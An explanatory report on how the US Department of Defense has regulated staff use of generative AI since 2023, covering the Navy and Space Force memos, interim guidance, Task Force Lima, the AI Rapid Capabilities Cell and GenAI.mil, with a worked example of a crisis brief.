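# US Department of Defense rules for generative AI use by military staffs

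## How staffs use language models and who makes the rules

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which the executive branch has also called the Department of War since September 2025, has no single set of rules for generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. Officials have issued rules piecemeal since 2023, adding to older law on secrecy, computer security and weapons. The rules affect many people. GenAI.mil, the department's own platform for generative AI, opened in December 2025 and had 1.3 million users by May 2026, out of about three million civilian and military employees, SOAA reported in *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*.

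Much of military staffs' use of language models is clerical. Leaders across the forces use chatbots to help with evaluations, awards, counselling statements and memos, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). DefenseScoop reported that the Army has told its doctrine writers to start using approved AI tools immediately. The stakes are higher with staff advice, meaning the estimates, summaries, plans and recommendations that officers and civilians prepare for a commander or senior official.

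### What a staff does

A commander of thousands of people cannot personally read every report or work out every plan, so a staff does that work in a fixed order. The US services' shared doctrine divides planning into seven steps, which The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)* summarises. The staff receives a task and begins planning. It analyses the mission, including what the higher headquarters wants, which forces are available and what the enemy can do. It then develops alternative plans, called courses of action, and wargames each one by playing it through against the enemy's likely responses. It compares them and recommends one. The commander approves a course of action, and the staff turns it into a plan or an order.

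By that point the commander is looking at a short comparison rather than the reports behind it. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning* describes the comparison's contents as the available courses of action "along with probable outcomes, costs, and risks". The commander makes the decision but relies on other people's summary, and can't tell from the comparison alone whether a sailing time in it is wrong.

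In September 2023 the Pentagon did not expect to use language models for planning for a while. Kimberly Sablon, who ran trusted AI and autonomy in its research office, thought they might eventually offer "recommended courses of action" in combat but urged caution even then, Bloomberg Law reported in *Generative AI at Pentagon Targets Data Analysis, Not Combatants* (2023). Staffs have since used them in planning, though unevenly. Members of a brigade staff wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that they used AI to keep their many planning documents consistent with one another. Their executive officer also used a tool to generate awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. AI "took a back seat" when the staff developed courses of action. Students at Marine Command and Staff College also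 used a language model more often in mission analysis, where planners want many ideas, than in the later steps, according to War on the Rocks.

Army scientists are working on the step that the brigade kept for people. They designed COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool, to do in seconds work that takes hours or days, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. None of these accounts is a survey, and people who write up their own experiments are probably more enthusiastic than most.

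Large headquarters also use decision-support tools, software that informs or recommends decisions that a person then makes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that combatant commands around the world now use one such tool, the Maven Smart System. The report opens with an assurance from Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This assurance doesn't cover how much of the advice leading up to those decisions a machine may write, or who has to look at it first.

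### What a language model is, and where it fails

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to generate new text, adding one likely fragment at a time. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are built on such models. In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the deputy secretary of defense wrote that they produce text with a level of detail and "apparent coherence" that once required a human author. But a model can invent a unit, a date or a reference and present it as fluently as accurate information. The Marine Corps' *Communicating the Release of USMC Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned users of "misleading, inaccurate, and ungrounded information". The Marine Corps (2024) also noted in its guidance that the same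 input can produce different answers, so two officers who ask a model to rank the same options may get different rankings.

If an officer asks why a language model ranked one plan above another, the model generates reasons that may be good but may not describe the computation that produced the ranking. To test the ranking, the officer has to go back to the evidence. Fluent writing can also hide a model's weakness at skills that planning requires. Military Strategy Magazine reported that language models lacked reliable calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory in experiments at the Army War College with staff officers from US Army Northern Command. That finding describes the models those officers used, and models have improved quickly since, especially at calculation.

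The third weakness is leakage, because whatever a user types goes to a computer that somebody else may own. A public chatbot is a commercial service on the open internet that is not approved for government data, and the company behind it may store the text, let employees read it or train later models on it. The Marine Corps also tells its people to expect no privacy for what they enter into government systems.

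The rules refer constantly to two security concepts that deal with leakage. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is government information that is not secret but that law or policy requires officials to protect, such as export-controlled technical data. An authority to operate is the formal security approval that a system needs before it may run on a department network. A designated official grants it after weighing and accepting the risk. The approval does not cover whether a model's answers are correct.

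### Who makes the rules, and how firmly they bind

The rules come from seven kinds of document.

| Kind of rule | Who issues it | What it does | What can follow from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Binds the whole department, the Secretary included | Depends on the act: prosecution, loss of funds, action by Congress or the courts |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | Orders agency heads to act or to change their policies | Correction or removal from above |
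| DoD directive | The Secretary or deputy secretary | Sets policy and assigns responsibilities, usually in 12 pages or fewer | Discipline; court-martial where the wording is a definite command |
| DoD instruction | The senior Pentagon official for the field | Sets policy in that field, with general procedures | As for a directive |
| Memorandum | The Secretary, or an official such as a chief information officer | Sets policy or gives guidance quickly | From loss of access to discipline, depending on the signatory and the wording |
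| Service message | A service's headquarters | Passes orders and information to one service | Discipline within that service |
| Voluntary toolkit | Usually the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI | Offers methods and checklists | Nothing, unless a binding rule requires its use |

The Department of War's instruction *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sets the procedure for issuing directives and instructions. It allows 160 working days for a new issuance after the draft leaves the office that wrote it, or 192 with an optional early legal review. A "directive-type memorandum" can serve the same purpose in 91 working days, but the department must normally absorb, reissue or cancel it within two years. The Secretary can also set policy outside this process by issuing a policy memorandum, which probably explains why so much of the department's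 AI policy takes the form of memoranda. Pete Hegseth issued the AI strategy of 9 January 2026 this way, addressing it to senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders and agency directors (Department of War, 2026). It affects staff officers only when one of those recipients turns it into an order.

Under the Department of War's instruction, senior officials such as a chief information officer may make policy only in their own fields and only through the formal process. A stand-alone memorandum from one of them therefore has less authority than one from the Secretary. But the chief information officer's office is responsible for the department's information systems and cybersecurity, so it can have a website blocked, and the block can be enforced without a court-martial.

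Presidential orders also reach staffs indirectly, through agency policies. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump made commanders and agency heads accountable for ensuring that AI use complies with civil liberties and privacy law. He told agencies to align their policies with the memorandum, review them every year, and end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. The final clause gives no one the right to enforce the memorandum against the government in court. Another clause rescinds the previous administration's National Security Memorandum-25, and a later president could likewise rescind NSPM-11.

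Statute is firmer than department instructions, and this has mattered in practice since January 2026. Hegseth's strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, GovCIO Media reported in *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. He listed authority to operate among the barriers, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A staff officer cannot waive an instruction, but the board can do so at its next meeting unless Congress has put the requirement into law.

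For people in uniform, the main penal provision is Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal statute for the armed forces. The Joint Service Committee on Military Justice, which maintains the manual for courts-martial, explains its three offences in a text of June 2015:

- Breaking a general order or regulation. The president, the Secretary of Defense, the secretary of a military department and certain senior commanders can issue these. Ignorance is no defence, and the maximum is a dishonourable discharge, loss of all pay and two years' confinement.
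- Disobeying any other lawful order. The prosecution must prove that the accused knew of the order. The maximum is a bad-conduct discharge, loss of all pay and six months.
- Dereliction of duty. It is enough that the accused should have known of the duty. Simple neglect carries up to three months' confinement and the loss of two-thirds of pay for three months, rising to 18 months and a bad-conduct discharge if someone dies or suffers grievous injury.

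Joseph L. Jordan's *UCMJ Article 92*, a defence lawyer's guide, gives the same maximum terms of confinement for the first two offences under the 2024 manual. A commander is far more likely to respond to a careless summary with counselling or a reprimand. Civilian employees, who write much of the staff advice, mostly fall outside the code and risk workplace discipline or the loss of a security clearance.

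Whether a rule can be enforced as a general order depends as much on its wording as on the rank of the person who issued it. The Joint Service Committee cautions that regulations which supply only "general guidelines or advice" may not be enforceable as general orders, and much AI guidance reads like advice. The Marine Corps guidance of December 2024 states that users "should distrust and verify" what a model gives them. It also makes commands responsible for ensuring that their people use a suitable risk framework. It names the department's Responsible AI Toolkit and two others, so the framework need not be the Toolkit. The Marine Corps' January 2026 service message, *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, is firmer, stating that all personnel "are responsible for" verifying output before official use. A general on the headquarters staff released the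 message, but whether that makes it a general order is arguable. If it does not, a prosecutor would have to show that the accused Marine knew of the message.

An officer who never checked a model's output could face a dereliction charge even if the guidance was too loose to enforce as an order. The duty may rest on a standard operating procedure or even on custom, and prosecutors may use manuals and training to show that the officer ought to have known of it. Pleading ignorance is also getting harder, as the Marine Corps has ordered every Marine, active or reserve, to complete a basic AI course by the end of 2026, Marine Corps Times reported in *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026).

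### A brief for a commander in a crisis

Suppose a hostile navy has begun stopping merchant ships in a strait, and a US commander wants a recommendation by seven the next morning. The staff has three options: escort the merchant ships, send a carrier group nearby as a show of force, or hold back and route shipping around the strait. At two in the morning, a major in the plans section opens an approved platform, a generative AI service that the department has authorised for specified kinds of government data. The major pastes in the staff's notes, asks the model to compare the three plans on risk, cost and time, and asks which is best. Within a minute, the model produces a tidy table and recommends escorting the ships. The table gives four days for minesweepers to arrive, a figure that does not appear in the notes.

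A military publication on DVIDS (2026), the department's media service, includes a sample prompt for a morning brief to a corps commander on which course of action the enemy is following. The prompt instructs the model to use only the sources provided, cite them, and stop to ask when information is missing or contradictory. Such instructions would make invented figures less likely and easier to spot, but they cannot rule them out.

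Four questions arise before the table reaches the commander. The first is whether the major may use this platform and put these notes into it. Plans for a real crisis are usually classified, and approval for CUI does not cover classified material. The second is who has to catch the minesweeper figure before seven o'clock, and whether anyone must tell the commander that a model wrote the comparison. The third is whether a statute, a presidential order or the supplier's contract forbids the use, however careful the major is. The fourth is whether Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, applies to software that only makes recommendations. Each question has its own rules, so the major could use the right platform, with permitted data and for a permitted purpose, and still give the commander a number that nobody had checked.

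## The 2023 restrictions on public chatbots

In the autumn of 2023, the Department of Defense had no department-wide generative AI platform. ChatGPT was less than a year old, but staffs were already trying such tools on their reports. Officials issued three documents about the tools in under six weeks. The Department of the Navy, which includes the Marine Corps, issued a memorandum on 6 September, and the Space Force issued another on 29 September. Interim guidance for the whole Department of Defense followed, which the Marine Corps later dated to 15 October.

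*Large Language Models*, DeLaCerda's article for military lawyers, cites a 2020 department instruction that requires personnel to handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) only on department systems or approved contractor systems. The Air Force's purchasing rules, under the heading *Use of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, refer contracting staff to that instruction and to an Air Force memo signed on 22 June 2023. An officer who pasted CUI into ChatGPT was therefore already breaking a rule before the autumn documents existed. Those documents mattered most for the other material a staff types, such as general questions, rough drafts and facts that nobody has marked as protected.

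### The Navy's advice

Jane Rathbun, the Department of the Navy's acting chief information officer, worried that language models save every prompt. Anyone who entered proprietary or sensitive information risked an "inadvertent release of sensitive or classified information", as quoted in Stars and Stripes (2025). She said commercial models such as ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's LLaMA were "not recommended for operational use cases", Federal News Network reported. She advised waiting until officials had determined which security controls the models needed and approved the models for use in controlled environments.

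DeLaCerda reads this as covering operational work even when it involves no CUI. For a staff, this is the memo's broadest restriction. Rewording an award citation is probably not operational work, but comparing plans for a commander who must choose one surely is. For other work, Rathbun relied on the existing rules about sensitive information and "distribution A" material, which officials have cleared for unlimited public release. She also wanted people to verify what the models wrote and to test any code in a separate environment before using it. The Navy would write further rules and provide access to models through Jupiter, its data and analytics platform.

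Rathbun made the leaders of each organisation accountable for the vulnerabilities, violations and unintended consequences that their users caused. A commander who let the staff experiment would be responsible for a lieutenant's careless prompt, so commanders had reason to forbid more than Rathbun did.

"Not recommended" is advice and probably too loose to enforce as a general order, but the Navy later described its position as a prohibition. In January 2025 an internal email told sailors not to use the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek "in any capacity". Commander Tim Hawkins, a Navy spokesman, told Stars and Stripes that the email only reminded sailors of the 2023 memo. He said they could not use any "publicly accessible, open-source AI programs or systems", and that DeepSeek was the latest example. His description is stricter than the wording the press quoted in 2023, so a sailor who relied on the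 original memo could have misjudged what the Navy would tolerate.

### The Space Force pause

Lisa Costa, the Space Force's chief technology and innovation officer, told all Guardians (Space Force members) in a memo that web-based generative AI tools "are not authorized" on government systems without specific approval, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Stars and Stripes. Approval had to come from her office, according to the Reuters report *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT*, published by KSL. Costa also paused the use of any government data in these tools. Federal News Network reported that the ban covered even public information, so a Guardian could not ask a chatbot to shorten a published press release for work.

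Costa expected the technology to "undoubtedly revolutionize our workforce". She called the measure temporary and planned to release new guidance within 30 days.

The pause affected at least 500 people who were using Ask Sage, a platform that gives government customers access to several companies' models. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, had been the first chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force, and had resigned in 2021 in protest at the Pentagon's slow adoption of new technology. "Clearly, this is going to put us years behind China", he wrote to Costa and other senior officials. He had an obvious commercial interest, but he also argued, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*, that people who lose a tool on their work computers will turn to personal devices and accounts, where the Space Force can't see what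 they type. By his account, some users in the department were already paying Ask Sage's $30 monthly fee themselves, which suggests that demand would continue despite the ban.

Chaillan also said that Ask Sage ran on government clouds, met the security requirements and had had no reported incidents among Guardians. But its official permission was limited. A Pentagon spokesman had told Bloomberg in July that the services could temporarily authorise Ask Sage for unclassified information that was releasable to the public. The company was still seeking permission to handle controlled information. The Space Force therefore took away a tool that could help with public material but that a planning staff could not properly have used for most of its work.

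### How harmless prompts add up

Costa cited "data aggregation risks" as the reason for the ban but did not elaborate. The term usually means that facts which give nothing away separately can reveal something when combined.

Suppose the staff working on the strait obeys every rule about protected information. Within a few hours, a logistics officer asks a public chatbot which ports within a day's sailing of the strait can berth a minesweeper, an operations officer asks how far apart merchant ships should sail in a convoy, and a weather officer asks for tides and moonrise in the strait from Thursday to Saturday. A student could have asked any of these questions, and the answers are in published handbooks. But someone who has all three prompts and can tell that they came from one headquarters has good reason to expect an escort operation with minesweepers at the end of the week, even though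 the commander has not yet chosen a plan.

The example works only if somebody keeps the prompts, an outsider gets hold of them, and the outsider can link them, perhaps through account names or network addresses. Rathbun was worried about the first condition. On the second, DeLaCerda notes that companies can sell data or change their terms of service, and that a security gap at DeepSeek exposed more than a million records, including what users had typed. Training on prompts could in theory also expose one user's input in an answer to somebody else, although a stolen log would be enough for aggregation. DeLaCerda considers exposure through training less likely in practice, because developers do much of the training before the public gets access and some let users keep their prompts out of it.

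In *An Emerging Risk*, Johnson, an Army strategist who teaches at the National Defense University, describes a slower kind of leak. Johnson imagines a student officer asking a chatbot for an essay on how China would respond to a combined exercise to resupply Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. The first prompt hints at an operation that American planners may be considering, and the follow-up questions show how the officer reasons about it. Johnson argues that an adversary could use millions of prompts to build a "cognitive fingerprint" of how American officers think about escalation, supply and allies.

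It is hard to say how much weight the risk of aggregation deserves, since Johnson gives no case of a foreign service reconstructing a military plan from prompts. In his main example of a leak, Samsung engineers gave source code and internal notes to ChatGPT in 2023, which disclosed the information directly rather than through aggregation. He is more convincing when he observes that approved tools do not remove the problem, because they collect the prompts of a whole workforce in one place. Better security makes that collection harder to steal, but it also makes it a more valuable target.

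Checking each prompt before sending it does not solve the aggregation problem, since each of the three questions about the strait would pass. Removing sensitive details makes the prompt vaguer and the answer less useful, so the user is always tempted to add a little more. DeLaCerda describes this problem for lawyers, but it applies equally to planners. A ban that includes public information, like Costa's, addresses aggregation but also rules out harmless uses.

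### The department's interim guidance

The department did not follow the Space Force. In interim guidance, Craig Martell, who then led the CDAO, urged the services and agencies to set up a process for each use instead of imposing outright bans. They were to document the risks of each use, decide which risks they could accept and justify the decision, and plan how to reduce the others. The department kept the guidance internal, but a CDAO spokesperson described its main points for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI* in November 2023.

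The firmest restrictions covered what users could enter into public tools. Users could not enter classified information or CUI, including personal and health data, and anything they did enter had to be approved for public release first. The approval requirement also excluded much unclassified material that was not CUI, often including a staff's working notes, because nobody had cleared it for release. Read literally, the rule would even require clearance for a question that an officer makes up on the spot.

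Officials probably did not intend to end all use of public chatbots. Captain Xavier Lugo, who led Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's new study group on generative AI, told DefenseScoop that public models were still useful for first drafts of non-operational documents. He saw no need to restrict access to them, only to repeat the existing rules on what people may share publicly. Martell also encouraged the services to set stricter limits than his if they wished, so Costa's ban did not conflict with his guidance.

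An officer's position therefore depended on the service. Applied to three requests that a planner might make of a public chatbot, the reported terms work out roughly like this:

| Request | Navy memorandum | Space Force memorandum | Interim guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten a published press release | Allowed, with human review | Forbidden without approval | Allowed |
| Answer a general question about convoys, for use in a live plan | Advised against | Forbidden without approval | Allowed if the question gives away nothing uncleared |
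| Compare plans from staff notes that contain CUI | Forbidden by the existing CUI rules | Forbidden | Forbidden |

All of these answers depend on what the officer types or what the work is for, not on whether the model's advice is good. Rathbun demanded verification, and the interim guidance advised users to cross-check outputs and encouraged them to label documents that a model had helped to write. A Pentagon spokesperson, commenting on the Space Force pause, mentioned doubts about the "traceability and validity" of answers. But the reported terms set no standard for checking a comparison of plans and did not require staffs to tell a commander that a model had produced it. The invented four days for the minesweepers would not have broken any of the 2023 data rules, because a made-up number is not protected information.

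### How the restrictions ended

Costa's 30 days expired at the end of October 2023. She spoke publicly about AI in space operations on 8 November, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's report of the event, *Space Force CTIO*, mentions no new guidance. The next rules came from the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force. In December, its chief information officer, Venice Goodwine, signed a policy for both airmen and Guardians. It required training, Federal News Network reported. Goodwine also warned people not to sign up for commercial tools with government accounts and advised them not to put non-public data into the tools. Her approach was much closer to Martell's than to Costa's.

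In practice the pause ended in June 2024, when the Air Force Research Laboratory released an experimental chatbot called NIPRGPT. Shaw's *NIPRGPT*, an article from Vandenberg Space Force Base, included Guardians among the chatbot's intended users. That September the Space Force opened an eight-week generative AI competition with more than 350 participants and problems ranging from battle management in space to childcare, according to Kane's *Space Force Generative AI Challenge Empowers Guardians Through Education and Collaboration*. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Paused AI Adoption in ’23; Now It’s Looking to Automate Ops*, Seth Whitworth, a senior Space Force official for cyber and data, looked back on the pause, recalling "fear that data would leak", and said that Guardians had since taken to using chatbots for everyday jobs such as performance reviews.

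The Space Force does not appear to have published an order lifting the pause. Costa had made an exception for approved tools, and once the Air Force supplied one about nine months later, the exception covered most of what Guardians wanted to do. Chaillan's prediction of falling "years behind China" would be right only if missing those months of practice set Guardians back by far more than nine months.

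The Navy memo's status is less clear. The Marine Corps marked it "superseded" in the reference list of its December 2024 guidance, which draws on newer Navy guidance and discourages commands from banning generative AI. Less than four weeks later, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Guiding Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the service's communications branch, listed the memo as a reference without that mark. A month after that, Hawkins was still calling it standing guidance. Whatever the memo's formal status, the Navy's policy had plainly changed by 2026. The chief information officer's office, which had urged caution in 2023, issued a memo that spring on speeding up AI adoption, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Navy*. The Department of the Navy was also presenting GenAI.mil as a way to use commercial tools for analysis and decision-making, ExecutiveGov reported.

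The CDAO followed the interim guidance with a fuller memorandum, known as the Guidelines and Guardrails, on 12 July 2024. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) presents it as the department's guidance on the risks of generative AI but does not mention whether it cancelled the earlier text. The Department of Defense instruction on public affairs cites the July memorandum as an authority. But the Marine Corps moved its people to GenAI.mil in January 2026 "in accordance with" the interim guidance and the Navy memo of September 2023. One of those references was an internal document from 2023, and the Marine Corps itself had listed the other as superseded.

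## Task Force Lima and the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

Task Force Lima was already at work when the Navy and the Space Force issued their memos. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, had created it on 10 August 2023 to study generative AI for the whole department. In her founding memorandum for the Department of Defense, she noted that language models were growing in popularity and capability around the world and brought "significant new risks" as well as opportunities. She wanted the department to explore their uses and work out protective measures at the same time. She set five objectives:

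- speed up promising generative AI projects, including ones that several services could share
- join scattered research efforts into one community of practice
- evaluate solutions across doctrine, organisation, training, equipment, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy
- educate people and build a culture of responsible use
- coordinate the department's dealings with other agencies, foreign partners, universities, civil society and industry

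Task Force Lima had no power to make rules. Hicks told it to "make recommendations for the relevant policy-making bodies to address". It could not publish guidance either, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*. It drafted the 2023 interim guidance, but the CDAO's leaders had to approve the text before it went to the services.

### Collecting requests and testing models

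Captain Xavier Lugo ran the task force with a core team of about 15, plus close to 500 contacts who helped alongside their main jobs. He planned to learn what people wanted, work with units already using models, and then compile the results for the CDAO Council, which would decide on policy. Personnel submitted ideas through a CDAO online portal. The task force had about 180 proposed uses by late 2023 and nearly 230 by March 2024, MeriTalk reported.

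Lugo estimated that roughly 60% of the requests were only for a chatbot, according to Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* (2024). Hicks also saw possible uses in assessing battle damage and summarising classified text. In late 2023 she told reporters that most commercial systems built on language models "aren't yet technically mature enough" to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI, and that responsible operational use required compliance. She did not ban these systems, and said in the same briefing that some people were already using models in their regular work, under human supervision.

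The task force tested models partly through the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series held about every 90 days in which combatant commands try new tools. In March 2024, staff from several commands took part in a single-blind test of a logistics tool, in which they had to quickly recommend how to move supplies. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who directed the series, said language models could save "hundreds and hundreds of hours", but MeriTalk's account of the test gives no error rates. Strohmeyer's teams also used models to plan activities and track changes in a competitor's behaviour, according to DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima preps new space for generative AI experimentation*.

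Lugo worried about the quality of summaries. He gave the example of a tool that condenses an officer's email but leaves out the one message ordering the officer to a meeting with the boss. An omission like this is harder to catch than an invented fact. The major preparing the brief on the strait could catch the model's invented figure of four days for the minesweepers by searching the staff's notes and not finding it. To discover that the model had dropped a warning about mines, the major would have to reread all the notes, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

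He also wondered who would be able to check the models in a generation or two. Today's experts learned their subjects by doing work that language models now do, such as reading thousands of documents as junior officers. If their successors skip that work, a headquarters could still require a person to review each summary but have nobody who knows enough to do it well.

The CDAO had asked the task force to set "acceptability criteria" for each use or group of uses, meaning how well a model must perform, and a "maturity model" for judging whether a given model met them. Lugo compared this to self-driving cars, which may be ready for some road conditions and not others. With finished criteria, a staff might have known how accurate a model had to be before anyone relied on it to summarise intelligence. The summary that the CDAO later published contains no such thresholds.

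### Fifteen areas of use

Radha Plumb, who succeeded Craig Martell as head of the CDAO, told reporters in December 2024 that the task force had analysed hundreds of workflows and tasks. Officials sorted them into 15 areas, which CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists under two headings:

| Warfighting | Enterprise management |
|---|---|
| Command and control, and decision support | Financial systems |
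| Operational planning | Human resources |
| Logistics | Enterprise logistics and supply chain |
| Weapons development and testing | Health care information management |
| Uncrewed and autonomous systems | Legal analysis and compliance |
| Intelligence activities | Procurement processes |
| Information operations | Software development and cybersecurity |
| Cyber operations | |

The brief on the strait would fall under operational planning or decision support. In the autumn of 2023, Lugo said that the task force would concentrate on "low-risk mission areas". A year later, more than half of the areas on the list concerned warfighting, including the planning work for which the Navy had advised its people not to use commercial models. The list only set priorities for experiments and didn't authorise anyone to use a model in any of these areas. It also included both autonomous systems and logistics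 without rating the risk of either.

### What the task force found

Hicks had given the task force 18 months. Plumb said it had made enough progress in 12, and she closed it on 11 December 2024. According to AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell*, she said the task force had submitted a detailed report and the department was releasing the executive summary. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments* (2024) inferred that the recommendations had arrived in August. Officials must have edited the summary later, because it cites President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI. In mid-2026 the CDAO still offered the public only the summary.

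The four key findings in CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* are:

- Generative AI has many possible uses in operations and administration, but units have to experiment to find them. Their pilots were already meeting technical and policy obstacles, especially when they tried to expand.
- The technology has important limits that make some uses risky. The task force named hallucinations (invented content), answers that nobody can explain, security weaknesses and a shortage of good ways to test models.
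- The department needs more skilled people and more computing power. Even the most advanced pilots were short of computing. Plumb had called the models "hugely infrastructure dependent" that summer, Washington Technology's *DOD’s generative AI task force will help set guardrails for broader use* (2024) reported.
- Policies have to change. The department designed its buying procedures for hardware, and its network approvals move more slowly than the security problems of generative AI.

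The finding on limits matters most for staff advice. The task force wrote that leaders must "only deploy GenAI" where it is "well suited" to the situation, and that users must understand what the technology can and cannot do before deploying it in "safety or security critical applications". If followed, this would require a commander to decide whether a language model is fit to compare plans before the staff uses one to do so, and the major to know that models invent figures before asking for a table.

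The summary doesn't define "well suited" or "security critical", and it doesn't name anyone to judge either. A comparison of plans for an armed escort is security-critical in the ordinary sense, since sailors could die if it is wrong, but a major preparing it as a table could regard the work as routine drafting. It is also unclear whether the summary covers a single request, because "deploy" better describes giving a headquarters a new tool.

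The finding was not binding either, because the summary is not an order. Lugo intended this. "We would not make decisions for anyone", he said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, explaining that the task force supplied information and left decisions to units and services. He also said its biggest lesson was to keep people involved, because generative AI is not "'fire and forget' technology". Staffs still had to look to the interim guidance, its 2024 successor and their own service's rules for actual limits.

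### Recommendations and plans

The task force recommended more pilots, closer work with industry and universities, and simpler policies so the best pilots could grow. It also proposed eight next steps, all led by the CDAO. None of these steps was a rule, though some could lead to rules if the responsible offices acted on them.

| Proposed step | Supporting offices | What it amounted to |
|---|---|---|
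| Set up places and exercises for trying out models | Defense Innovation Unit, combatant commands | A plan |
| Follow new models and new ways of testing them | Operational test office | A plan |
| Help other agencies develop security standards | Chief information officer; acquisition, policy and intelligence offices | A plan that might produce standards |
| Research secrecy problems and expand secure chatbots such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT | Chief information officer, intelligence office | A plan |
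| Write and fund a strategy for buying generative AI | Defense Innovation Unit, chief information officer | A plan |
| Keep building and reconciling guidelines, guardrails and policies | Policy office | A proposal to make rules, without their text |
| Speed up authority to operate and maintain a dashboard of approved models | Chief information officer | A proposal to change existing rules, plus a reference tool |
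| Share information, write guidance on low-risk experiments and reward leaders who start responsible pilots | Military departments | A plan for advice and incentives |

The research on secrecy was to include "classification by aggregation", the kind of risk Costa had cited for the Space Force. The task force also wanted secure chatbots to spread faster, so that people would have less reason to type government information into public ones. Nicolas Chaillan had made a similar argument against the Space Force's pause.

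The dashboard was probably the most useful item for an officer wondering whether a platform is allowed. It was meant to let commands see which language models had an authority to operate and which had only interim permission for testing.

The task force set no deadlines in the summary and didn't propose that staffs label machine-written advice, record how they checked it or tell the commander that a model had produced it. Follow-up on the guardrails depended on the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found the office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

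### The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

On the day she closed the task force, Plumb launched the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to carry out its recommendations. The CDAO ran the cell with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for outreach to Silicon Valley and other technology centres. Clark's *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots* quotes Doug Beck, the unit's director, as saying the partnership would take account of "standards, policy and requirements from the beginning".

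The cell began with about $100 million from the research budgets for 2024 and 2025. Breaking Defense reported that $40 million was for small and non-traditional companies, $35 million for four pilots, $20 million for "sandboxes" and $5 million for testing in the experiments that Strohmeyer had directed. The sandboxes were secure computing environments for trying out models. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle each provided one.

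The CDAO would run two pilots to support warfighting and two for enterprise management, working with combatant commands and other organisations in 90-day increments. The cell would try a technology quickly, find out whether it worked and whether people used it, and buy it for wider use if the results justified that, according to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*. Plumb gave no date for getting tools to users. She summed up her approach as "better brakes make faster trains" and said the department needed "its own reliability standards", which would vary by use, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*.

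These pilots could have shown which uses suit generative AI, a question the task force had left open. Jonathan Elliott, the cell's first director, said that if a prototype solved a particular logistics problem, the department would know that logistics was a "right field for generative AI". He acknowledged that a tool might also make people perform worse, and he planned to test throughout development instead of once at the end.

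The pilots took longer to produce anything than the launch had suggested. Plumb said in December 2024 that they would start "immediately", but the cell's teams were only about to begin building prototypes some six months later, according to SIGNAL Media's *Novel DoD Group Begins Prototype Production*. Elliott and other officials would not describe the uses in detail, citing classification. In January 2025, Plumb announced a 90-day test at Indo-Pacific Command that may have been part of the same effort, but did not identify it as one of the four pilots. Defense One's *Pentagon to test how generative AI would perform in fight with China* (2025) reported that the test used a prototype from the defence companies Anduril and Palantir to give commanders more time to make decisions.

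General-purpose chatbots spread much faster. In July 2025 the CDAO awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). It was also giving combatant commands and the Joint Staff access to commercial models through an Army service built on Ask Sage, which the Space Force had paused using two years earlier. That August, according to the CDAO, the deputy secretary moved the whole office under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief.

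The cell's main public achievement was the launch of GenAI.mil that December. CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) credits the cell with driving the launch. Elliott's official biography, CDAO's *Jonathan Elliott*, describes a launch "to three million users", but Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) reports that the platform had just under 1.7 million by July 2026.

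The department gave language models to its whole workforce without publishing results from the four pilots, and it does not appear to have published any since. Some headquarters may have seen classified findings. Officers on planning staffs without access to any such findings have to judge for themselves whether a model compares plans reliably.

### The cell's standing in 2026

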